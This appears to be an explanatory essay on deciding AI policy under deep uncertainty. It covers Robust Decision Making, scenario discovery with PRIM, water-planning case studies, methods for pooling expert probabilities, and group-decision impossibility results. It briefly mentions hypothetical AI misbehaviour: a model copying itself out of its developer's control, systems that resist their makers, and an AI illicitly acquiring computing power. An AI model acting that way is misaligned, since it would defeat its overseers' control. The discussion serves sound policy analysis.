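| Levers | Actions they could take | The five policies; the threshold for using standby powers |
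| Relationships | How levers and uncertainties produce results | How licensing changes the number of developers; whether more developers mean more accidents |
| Measures | How the parties judge results | Deaths; economic growth; the market share of the largest firms |

Next, the analysts test each policy against many futures, each a different combination of values for the uncertainties. Ten uncertainties with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so analysts usually run a sample that covers each range evenly. They then pick out the futures in which a policy fails by a standard the parties have set, and look for what those futures have in common. The parties revise the policy to do better in those futures, compare the costs and benefits of the versions, and repeat the cycle until they settle on a version.

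Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis "backward", because it starts from a plan and works back to the assumptions that would make it fail. Their example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California whose 25-year plan, written in 2005, ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 futures.

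Most of the six uncertainties did little harm by themselves. The failures occurred when three conditions coincided: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency had expected. The researchers then tested a version in which the agency would check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown, and act if it had. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage early on, which failed in 25.

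The agency couldn't have found that version with a score table. Each cell contains one score for a whole worldview, so the −40 for licensing under normal technology doesn't show how much of the harm comes from slower adoption and how much from shutting out small firms. In RDM, analysts vary each belief separately and the model calculates the result, so they can find out which beliefs change it.

### Drawing a box around the failures

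Analysts need help finding what the failures have in common across thousands of results. They call this step scenario discovery and often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

Suppose an analyst tests standby powers in 1,000 simulated futures and the policy fails in 200. PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures. For each uncertainty, it tries cutting a thin slice, say 5% of the futures, from the top or bottom of the range. It then makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest failure rate.

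One uncertainty might be the number of months of warning between the trigger and the danger. If the 50 futures with the longest warning contain no failures, cutting them raises the share of failures from 200/1,000 = 20% to 200/950 = 21%. Cutting 50 futures based on an irrelevant uncertainty would remove about 10 failures and leave the share at 190/950 = 20%. PRIM therefore cuts the 50 futures with the longest warning first, then considers every possible slice of the remaining 950. It is "patient" because it cuts thin slices, whereas a large early cut could discard many failures.

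Eventually the box might contain only futures with less than six months of warning and monitors that miss more than 30% of large training runs. Say this box has 180 futures, and standby powers fail in 150 of them. Two numbers describe how good the box is:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 150/200 = 75%

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box = 150/180 = 83%

Coverage usually falls as density rises. PRIM's starting box had 100% coverage but only 20% density, while a tiny box might contain only failures but leave most failures outside it. PRIM produces a series of boxes for the analyst to choose from. She will usually prefer one with few conditions, because two conditions are easier to discuss than seven.

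A policymaker learns from this box that standby powers are weakest when a short warning coincides with poor monitoring. Outside the box they fail in only 50 of 820 futures, or about 6%. She could pay for better monitoring or set the trigger lower, then ask the analyst to run the futures again. If she thinks the combination is too unlikely to worry about, she can keep the policy as it is, knowing that it relies on that judgment. The 50 remaining failures may have another cause, which the analyst can look for by running PRIM on those 820 futures.

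The density of 83% and the overall failure rate are shares of the futures that the analyst chose to run, so neither is a probability. Suppose she had spread the warning times evenly between 0 and 24 months, and a critic persuades her to extend the range to 48. Half of the 1,000 new futures then have more than 24 months of warning. If none of those fail, the number of failures drops from 200 to about 100, and the failure rate from 20% to about 10%, although the policy is the same. But the box still ends at six months, and its coverage and density hardly change. The edges of a box are therefore safer to quote than the share of futures in which a policy fails.

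### The Colorado River Basin Study

One of the largest applications of RDM concerned the Colorado River, which provides water and power to nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year equally between the four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the three Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot supplies about two average households. A 1944 treaty allots another 1.5 million acre-feet a year to Mexico.

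In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, began studying whether the river could meet these commitments for the next 50 years. RAND first tried RDM for the bureau, which then adopted it to find the system's weaknesses and test remedies.

The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for the operation of the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures. The flows came from historical records, evidence of the climate in earlier centuries, and climate models. For each future, the bureau's existing planning model calculated monthly conditions for the river and 12 reservoirs from 2012 to 2060. The analysts focused on two requirements. The Upper Basin had to let an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream over every ten-year period, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir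 behind Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

Under the existing rules, the system failed in many futures. The Lower Basin was vulnerable if flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions had occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, all at least 2°F warmer, they could arise even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past. The Upper Basin was mainly vulnerable to a pattern of declining flow that appeared only in projections.

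The parties assembled four packages of measures. One focused on a reliable water supply and another on the environment. The third combined the first two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. In each simulated year, an imaginary manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next measure on the list if the readings were too low.

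In futures with declining flow, the reliability and all-inclusive packages protected Lake Mead most often, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well and cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year. The package of common measures limited the cost, and most of the parties could accept everything in it, but it also gave less protection. The all-inclusive package contained measures that some parties might have found unacceptable.

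The analysts defined regret here as the extra water needed each year to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet, and the region later developed the measures with the least regret. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that conserving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater consistently helped.

In many futures, none of the packages was enough. Follow-up work found that if a severe decline in flow is about 30% likely, the region will probably need more drastic changes, such as new pricing, water markets or new technology. Each party can compare this 30% threshold with its own beliefs, so the parties don't have to agree on a single estimate.

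### Can people agree on a decision without agreeing on the assumptions?

RDM's supporters say it can help people who expect different futures agree on what to do. The score table can be used to check when this works. As in the info-gap example, assume that normal technology is always twice as likely as mirage. The policy with the highest expected value then depends only on the probability of autonomous power:

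| Probability of autonomous power | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 16% | Support for open release |
| About 16% to 45% | Standby powers |
| Above about 45% | Licensing of powerful models |

Two legislators who put the probability at 20% and 40% disagree a lot about AI, but both should vote for standby powers. If they put it at 10% and 50%, they should vote differently from each other, and neither is making a mistake. Running the analysis backward can show that a disagreement doesn't affect the decision, but when it does, the analysis can't change that.

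In 2007, Congress debated whether renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. Insurers had stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government had offered to cover very large losses to bring them back. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for.

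The guarantee saved money across a very wide range of assumptions about terrorism and future politics, so legislators could disagree widely about both and still agree that renewal would save money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing, which many people found unrealistic. Congress did renew the guarantee, though this doesn't show that the analysis changed anyone's vote.

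Lempert and colleagues also say that RDM helped the Inland Empire agency win support for its water plan from people who doubted climate change. This is plausible because the agency would do much of the extra spending only if the gap between supply and demand grew, so a sceptic would expect not to pay for it. But the claim comes from the institute that did the analysis, and Lempert lists a fuller evaluation of RDM's effects as future work.

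The later history of the Colorado River is less encouraging. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) describes how the bureau kept developing these methods after the 2012 study. The bureau assembled 400 sequences of river flow for the rules that would apply after 2026. According to *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025), the purpose was to identify conditions that could lead to bad results, not to predict the future.

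The seven states still had not agreed by a federal deadline in February 2026, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). In August the federal government imposed its own plan, which the Interior Department (2026) presents as a ten-year framework for later guidelines. Under the plan, the Lower Basin states will lose 1.25 million acre-feet a year, while the Upper Basin states face no mandatory cuts, according to KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026). California's negotiator complained that three states could not carry the responsibility of all seven. Colorado's negotiator replied that the Upper Basin already faces mandatory cuts because of the drought.

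Nothing suggests that RDM caused the deadlock, and the states might have been further apart without it. But by 2026 the main dispute was about who would go without water. Each state could accept every simulated result and still want another state to take the cuts. Similarly, if licensing protects large AI companies from smaller competitors, the two groups may oppose each other even if they agree on what licensing would do.

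### When the choice of measure changes the answer

The Inland Empire analysis used a single measure of success, total cost. AI policies have several aims, and merging them into one score would require deciding, for example, how much competition to give up for fewer accidents. Many-objective RDM keeps the measures separate. A search program generates many policies and keeps those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The analysts then test these policies in thousands of futures and let the parties compare the tradeoffs.

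The search might compare three versions of a licensing law. The first prevents eight accidents and drives 50 small firms out of business, the second prevents six and drives out 20, and the third prevents five and drives out 40. The search drops the third because the second is better on both measures. The parties have to decide for themselves whether preventing two more accidents is worth losing 30 more firms.

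The University of Colorado's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes how researchers applied this approach to the Colorado, hoping it would help with renegotiating the river's rules.

Analysts who keep the measures separate must still decide how to define each one. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) studied this choice in *Rival Framings*, using the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. Their operators have to generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. The researchers searched for good operating policies several times, each time with different mathematical definitions of the same three aims.

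When protecting Hanoi from floods was defined as minimising expected damage, the resulting policies raised the risk of a catastrophic flood in order to generate more electricity. An average can hide such a risk. For example, a policy that causes one unit of damage every year averages 1, while one that causes 90 units once a century averages 0.9, so the second looks better. Measuring the worst case instead also gave a poor picture of the tradeoffs, because the worst case depends on a single extreme result that can easily change with a new set of simulated years.

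Analysts modelling AI policy would face the same choice. Average yearly harm would suit people in the normal technology camp, who worry about recurring problems such as fraud and misplaced trust. People in the autonomous power camp would want a measure that reflects rare disasters. The analysts could favour either camp by their choice of measure, even if they didn't commit to any assumption about AI.

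### What a model of AI policy might contain

Nobody appears to have published a completed RDM study of AI policy. The simulation by Barnett and colleagues doesn't qualify because it didn't vary its assumptions about the world. There are, however, proposals for such studies and one close precedent.

A 2023 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, recommends an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated actors follow their own rules and respond to one another. For AI policy, the actors might be companies, governments, campaign groups and users. A company might speed up when a rival does, and a government might tighten its rules after an accident. The modeller would run the program under tens of thousands of combinations of assumptions and identify the combinations that lead to bad results. An algorithm would then search for sets of measures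 that do well in those bad futures, and the modeller would test the sets it finds on the full range of futures.

The series warns against using a standard economic model in which everyone is rational and foresees the future, because a rapid advance in AI could cause surprise and panic. It describes its own sketches of possible models as very rough.

A project proposed in 2026 would focus on shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the world's advanced chips. Its model would vary whether TSMC's factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled chips and how the Dutch government controlled exports of chipmaking machines. Think tanks could adapt a shared open-source program to test their own plans, possibly with help from a consultancy. The proposer did not know of anyone already doing this for AI governance.

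The precedent is Edmundo Molina-Perez's 2016 study of invention, imitation and international rivalry in climate technology. In his model, inventors in advanced economies build on existing technology, while emerging economies copy and adapt it. He combined 12 climate scenarios with 300 sets of assumptions about technology to make 3,600 futures, and tested seven mixes of carbon taxes and subsidies. An international carbon tax could move the world away from fossil fuels, but in many futures too slowly to meet the Paris Agreement's goals. Uncertainty about technology mattered as much as uncertainty about the climate, and no policy did well in every future.

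A similar model could cover the spread of AI between countries. Loss of control would be harder to include, because Molina-Perez could base the climate part of his model on established climate models, but no equivalent exists for an AI system that resists its makers.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses RDM mainly to support an argument. Mengesha criticises AI companies' safety policies for assuming that prevention will work, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, including one in which a model copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their planned responses, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts between them.

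The registry would use selected scenarios, so it would not find the unexpected combinations that scenario discovery can. But it doesn't need an agreed model of AI. Mengesha points out that people who can't agree on probabilities can still tell one another how they would respond to harm or to new evidence of it.

### Can a simulation be neutral?

An exploratory model varies only the numbers its builders left open, so its results still depend on the assumptions they built in. Suppose a modeller assumes that AI causes harm only as organisations adopt it, which is the central belief of the normal technology camp. Requiring a licence to train models will then do little good in any future where adoption is slow, however many futures she runs. A model that assumes every additional developer raises the chance of losing control would be just as biased towards the autonomous power camp. Colorado's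 analysts had an easier starting point, since nobody disputes that a reservoir falls when more water leaves than enters.

A popular model could also spread its faults. The 2026 proposal acknowledges that if several think tanks adapted the same program, they would be more likely to make the same mistakes than they are now.

The modeller's worldview can also influence the analysis through the ranges she chooses. If she assumes that AI will speed up research by at most a factor of three, none of her futures will resemble the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the factor is 50. Widening a range may hardly affect the box, as in the earlier example with warning times, but only if the original range already included the failures. A range that is too narrow leaves out the dangerous futures and makes the policy seem safer than it is.

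Other futures are missing because nobody thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main obstacle to analysing catastrophic AI risk is that analysts cannot list the events whose probabilities they would need to estimate. They also tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before. The paper proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. RDM analysts could use the accounts without the underwriters' probabilities. An account might reveal an uncertainty or a causal link to add to the model, and they could test policies against it without knowing how likely it is.

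In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) accepts that both experts and decision makers will be surprised. He recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and having experts and the public work out robust solutions together.

Using several models is a good way to address the worry about hidden assumptions. The normal technology and autonomous power camps could each approve a model, and analysts could run all five policies through both. If standby powers failed under the same conditions in both models, everyone would have reason to examine those conditions. If standby powers failed in only one model, the analysts could look for the causal link that explains the difference. But they should not average the two failure rates, because the result would depend on how many futures they ran in each model, and that number is unrelated to which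 model is right.

Deliberation is most useful for setting the ranges, because anyone who finds one too narrow can ask for a wider one and see what changes. It helps less with futures that no participant has imagined, though a more varied group will probably imagine more. Participants also need to understand the model well enough to object to it, which takes time that a legislature may not have.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be difficult to recruit because RDM would require somebody to model how AI might develop to 2035 or 2045, and they see little meaning in such scenarios. They would not, however, have to give a probability of catastrophe.

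## Combining beliefs, and agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

Legislators who disagree about which worldview is right may still want a single set of weights to act on. Several formulas can combine their beliefs into one set, but the choice of formula can greatly change the result. Combining people's values as well as their beliefs is harder, since people sometimes agree on a policy only because they hold contradictory beliefs about the facts.

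### How exact do the weights have to be?

The weights determine how much each column of the score table counts. Suppose the legislature sets the mirage view aside, gives autonomous power a weight of p, and gives normal technology the rest. The expected values of the three leading policies are then:

open release = 40 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 40 − 100p

standby powers = 15 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 15 + 35p

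licensing = −40 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = −40 + 140p

Open release wins if p is below 0.185, standby powers win between 0.185 and 0.524, and licensing wins above 0.524. Both boundaries were slightly lower in the example with simulated futures because that example gave the mirage view some weight.

As in that example, the legislature may need to know only which band p lies in. Members who put p at 0.15 and 0.22 nearly agree about AI but should vote differently. However, choosing the wrong policy this close to a boundary lowers the score only slightly. If p is 0.22, choosing open release instead of standby powers lowers it from 22.7 to 18. If p is 0.9, choosing open release instead of licensing lowers it from 86 to −50.

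The weight on autonomous power differs from the probability of catastrophe. Someone could think it 60% likely that AI systems will become actors in their own right and still expect people to keep control of them. Most published estimates are of catastrophe, so an analyst needs more information before using them as weights.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

The sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started with median estimates of 0.001 and 0.25 for an existential catastrophe. Linear pooling takes the average of the probabilities, with equal weights here:

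(0.001 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.1255, or about 12.6%

The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the two groups' odds are 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.001 and 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.333. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.0183, which converts back to a probability of 0.0183/1.0183, or about 1.8%. The two methods' results therefore differ sevenfold.

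Linear pooling averages the two estimates, so it gives about half the higher one however low the other is. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average would still be 12.5%, while the geometric mean would be 0.06%. A single participant who says zero makes the geometric mean zero, overriding everyone else's estimate.

The formulas also handle new evidence differently. Suppose both groups see a warning sign that multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptics' estimate rises to 1.0% and the concerned group's to 76.9%, which average 39.0%. If the groups had averaged their estimates first and then updated the joint 12.6%, they would have reached 58.9%. The geometric mean gives the same result in either order.

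A compensating advantage of linear pooling is that, with more than two possibilities, the probability it gives one of them doesn't depend on how the others are grouped. Suppose one person gives 80% to mirage, 10% to normal technology and 10% to autonomous power, and another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. Linear pooling gives autonomous power 30%, whether or not an analyst merges the other two possibilities into one. The geometric method gives it 32% when they are separate and 25% when they are merged, so someone could shift the result by regrouping the possibilities.

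| | Linear pooling | Geometric mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimates of 0.1% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Estimates of 0.0001% and 25% | 12.5% | 0.06% |
| Tenfold evidence, applied before pooling | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| Tenfold evidence, applied after pooling | 58.9% | 15.4% |
| Autonomous power, three columns | 30% | 32% |
| Autonomous power, two columns | 30% | 25% |

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) treat consistent updating as a basic requirement on groups. They extend to groups an old argument that a person who updates inconsistently can accept a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that a group can behave like a single rational agent, both in its choices and in how it learns, only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. This result assumes that the group respects its members' unanimous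 preferences to a minimal degree, and that small changes in members' views never make the group's views change abruptly.

This is a good argument for using the geometric mean in a body that will meet again as evidence comes in. It is weaker for a legislature that votes once. The geometric method's result can also change depending on how worldviews are divided up, and nobody has a neutral list of them.

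Both formulas assume that people have interpreted much the same evidence differently. Suppose instead that two inspectors each put the chance that a model will fail at 50%, then run separate tests and each lower their estimate to 20%. Each test has cut the odds of failure to a quarter of what they were. Together, the tests cut the odds to a sixteenth, which is a probability of about 6%, but either pooling formula would give 20%.

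### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes that experts report more than one number. Each expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The analyst can calculate three quantities from this triplet:

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. The first represents the earlier example of an expert with complete evidence, and the second represents the expert with very little. Belief and plausibility are both 0.25 in the first triplet, but they are 0.001 and 0.997 in the second.

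Sceptics and concerned experts could have identical beliefs in this sense. Lohn gives the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which reproduce their estimates of 0.001 and 0.25. If these were their real triplets, the two groups should discuss the evidence against catastrophe, because they would already agree about the evidence for it. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, so the example shows only what is possible.

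Lohn combines the beliefs of independent experts using rules from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. He compares the experts to witnesses. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, a jury has 80% belief in the person's guilt, but the other 20% does not count as evidence of innocence.

Under both Yager's rule and Dempster's rule, the analyst multiplies the experts' figures. Suppose one expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe and 0.85 to no catastrophe, and another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

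The result depends even more on how she interprets the original 15% and 20%:

| What the analyst assumes about the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| It is all ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| It is all certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| It is all certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
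| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles. When there are two outcomes and no ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds.

Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming, that no rule is always best and that some give paradoxical results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described a famous example of such a result. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the main danger is misuse, another is 99% sure that it is loss of control, and each gives accidents the remaining 1%. Accidents are the only possibility they share, so Dempster's rule assigns them 100%. Lohn also notes that experts have more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating belief or plausibility, though they may find it easier to judge how reliable a source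 is than whether its claim is true.

Triplets are most useful for deciding whether to use the weight bands at all. If experts applied the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] to the autonomous power view itself, p would be 0.25 and standby powers would rank first. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the range from belief to plausibility covers all three bands. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always bound the probability, but a range that wide is still a reason to use rules that don't need agreed probabilities.

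### Should policymakers use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They say a forecaster has no similar past events or reliable model to draw on, and so can only cite a good record of past forecasts.

They use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record doesn't help with rare events. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If events of every probability were equally common, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably from their logarithmic scores who was better, and around a trillion with the Brier score, another standard measure. The logarithmic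 score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so anyone unsure has an incentive to pick a higher number.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect pooling forecasts to help, since forecasters may share the same biases. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

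In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replied in Lawfare that governments have long regulated risks they could not measure precisely, such as those from pandemics and genetic modification. He says that if reasonable disagreement were enough to rule out restrictions, it would also rule out a large share of existing law. He recommends maximin where a technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

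Tokson also thinks the estimates have some basis. An expert can break extinction into steps, find precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities. For example, AI already outperforms people in narrow fields, existing systems sometimes pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

Breaking the problem into steps makes an estimate easier to criticise, but may not make it more precise. Suppose reasonable people put the chance of very capable AI between 50% and 90%, the chance that it is then misaligned between 10% and 50%, and the chance that misalignment then leads to extinction between 5% and 50%. The product ranges from 0.25% to 22.5%, a 90-fold gap. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more, far above the tournament's 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise one such survey because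 the people who chose to respond may not be typical. In the score table, maximin selects transparency rules, which are much milder than the restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

But a legislature that supports open release on the basis of expected value is acting as if p were below 0.185, even if it declines to name a number. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Transparency rules fit that description, scoring 10 in both columns, but for any value of p, some other policy has an expected value at least 11 points higher. A commenter on their essay asked why a policy shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

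A different objection to the probabilities, made in 2026, is that they are not "canonical". A probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it as evidence accumulates. The chance of a particular asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because everyone accepts the same physics and each new observation narrows the estimate. The AI camps, however, disagree about the mechanism itself. If two worldviews predict the events so far equally well, those events don't change anyone's odds between them, even those of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

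Some evidence may even push people further apart. When a new model finds many unknown flaws in software, one camp may see a greater danger of attack and another a better tool for defence. Defining catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some people do, is also a problem because no finite stretch of history can establish that humanity will never recover.

One critic replied with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its astronomers could still estimate the danger from an approaching one, and the critic argued that people can similarly learn a great deal about AI from algorithms, economics and politics. The response was that the astronomers agree on how meteors behave.

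The argument is convincing for evidence that both worldviews predict, but less convincing for all evidence before a catastrophe, because the AI Futures Project expects a very different timetable from Narayanan and Kapoor. Each passing year is evidence for one timetable over the other, even if it provides little evidence about whether people would lose control. The proposed remedy is for rival camps to agree beforehand on an observable precursor, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power by itself, and on which way it should move their estimates.

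### Why a group can't always average beliefs and values

So far the legislators have disagreed only about probabilities. If they also score outcomes differently, a natural approach is to average the probabilities, average the scores, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Most people would also want to respect the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one policy to another if all its members do.

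In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that a group can maximize expected value and respect its members' unanimous preferences when everyone agrees on the probabilities. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proved that these goals conflict when people disagree. It considers a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. The group adopts any belief that all its members share, and it never chooses a policy when every member prefers another. The only procedures that satisfy these conditions copy one member's beliefs. Philippe Mongin proved a related impossibility in 1995 for groups that follow the standard theory of expected value.

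Each member calculates expected value by multiplying each outcome's probability by its score and adding the results. To respect unanimity, the group must add up its members' expected values, with a fixed weight for each member. But a group with its own beliefs and values must also multiply a single group probability by a single group score for each outcome, and the weighted sum of the members' products usually can't be written that way.

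Suppose two parties put the chance of a serious AI incident at 0.9 and 0.1, and the group weights them equally. These are the amounts that different benefits add to the group's total:

| Benefit | If it comes only with an incident | If it comes only without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 points to party 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| 10 points to party 2 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The row for party 1 implies that the group considers an incident nine times as likely as no incident, while the row for party 2 implies one-ninth as likely, so no single probability fits both. The conflict disappears if the parties have the same beliefs, if their scores are proportional, or if one party's weight is zero, which makes the other a dictator.

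### A law that both parties want

Suppose Congress considers a law that bars states from regulating AI until a federal review is complete. Party 1 wants strict rules and expects a serious incident before the review to lead to a strict federal law. Party 2 wants light rules and expects no incident, so it thinks the review would recommend leaving the industry alone. Whichever party is wrong loses more than the other gains, because it is stuck with a national policy it dislikes and can no longer turn to the states.

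| | Incident comes first | No incident | Chance the party gives an incident | Value the party expects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Party 1 | 10 | −20 | 0.9 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Party 2 | −20 | 10 | 0.1 | −2 + 9 = 7 |
| Both together | −10 | −10 | | |

Both parties vote for the law, although together they will lose 10 points whatever happens. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. If the group pools the parties' probabilities linearly, it assigns an incident a probability of 0.5. The law's expected value is then −5 for each party, so the group overrules the unanimous vote and rejects the law, however it weights the parties' interests.

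### Three tests for spurious agreement

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each must think he has more than a five-in-six chance of winning. They can't both be right, so the fact that both men want the duel is not enough reason for society to endorse it.

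They therefore restrict the Pareto principle to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that a group satisfies the restricted principle exactly when its beliefs are a weighted sum of its members' beliefs and its values are a weighted sum of their values. A group can therefore average both, and the two sets of weights can differ, so it could give more weight to experts' beliefs while counting everybody's interests equally. Because the parties disagree about the chance of an incident, the restricted principle doesn't require the group to support the law, even though all the parties do.

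*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even when people agree on probabilities, the restricted principle can contradict what everyone would prefer after sharing their private information. For example, the two inspectors might both vote to block the model when they each see a 20% chance of failure, but both approve it if sharing their information lowers their estimate to 6%.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use a test that allows some disagreement about probabilities. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it, and if they would all still prefer it under at least one shared probability, q. Party 1 gains from the law only if q is above 2/3, and party 2 only if q is below 1/3. No value of q satisfies both, so the law fails the test.

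Their test would allow many deals between people who disagree. In one of their examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, and an investor who thinks the chance is 30% funds it in exchange for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they both put the chance at 90%, so the deal depends on sharing risk and not on the disagreement.

An amendment could make the law pass too. If states kept their existing rules until the review, the party that turned out to be wrong might lose 4 points instead of 20. Both parties would then have an expected gain at any q between about 0.29 and 0.71, and together they would gain 6 points whatever happened.

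The third test, from *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014), uses every mixture of the beliefs that people actually hold, without requiring a decision about whose belief is correct. Here that means every q from 0.1 to 0.9. If the group adds up the parties' points with equal weight, the law scores −10 throughout that range, so it fails.

They also have a version that doesn't require adding up points. A policy fails that version if, at every q in the range, some alternative would be better for everyone. At a q of 0.5, both parties would be better off without the law. At 0.9, party 1 would still want the law, but party 2 could pay 12 points to party 1 to drop it, which would leave both better off than under the law. The law therefore fails if such payments are possible, and otherwise this version is inconclusive.

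In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bet between two economists over what was inside a pillow. Each was 90% sure of being right, and they bet $100. To find out, they had to cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of a new one. Each expected to gain $55, although together they were certain to lose $50.

The second and third tests can disagree because Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler allow any shared probability, including one outside the range of people's actual beliefs. They reason that if some of the parties must be wrong, all of them may be. But they recognise that this makes their test easy to manipulate. Suppose a lobbyist adds a third possibility, in which the law leads to a grand bargain worth 30 points to each party. Both parties consider this impossible. If they shared a belief that gave it a 20% chance and split the rest equally between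 the other two outcomes, each would expect 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2. The law would then pass their test, although neither party had changed its opinion. It would still fail Brunnermeier and colleagues' test, because no mixture of the parties' beliefs gives the bargain any chance. Anyone using the no-betting test should therefore get the parties to agree on the list of possible outcomes first.

### The case for respecting the agreement anyway

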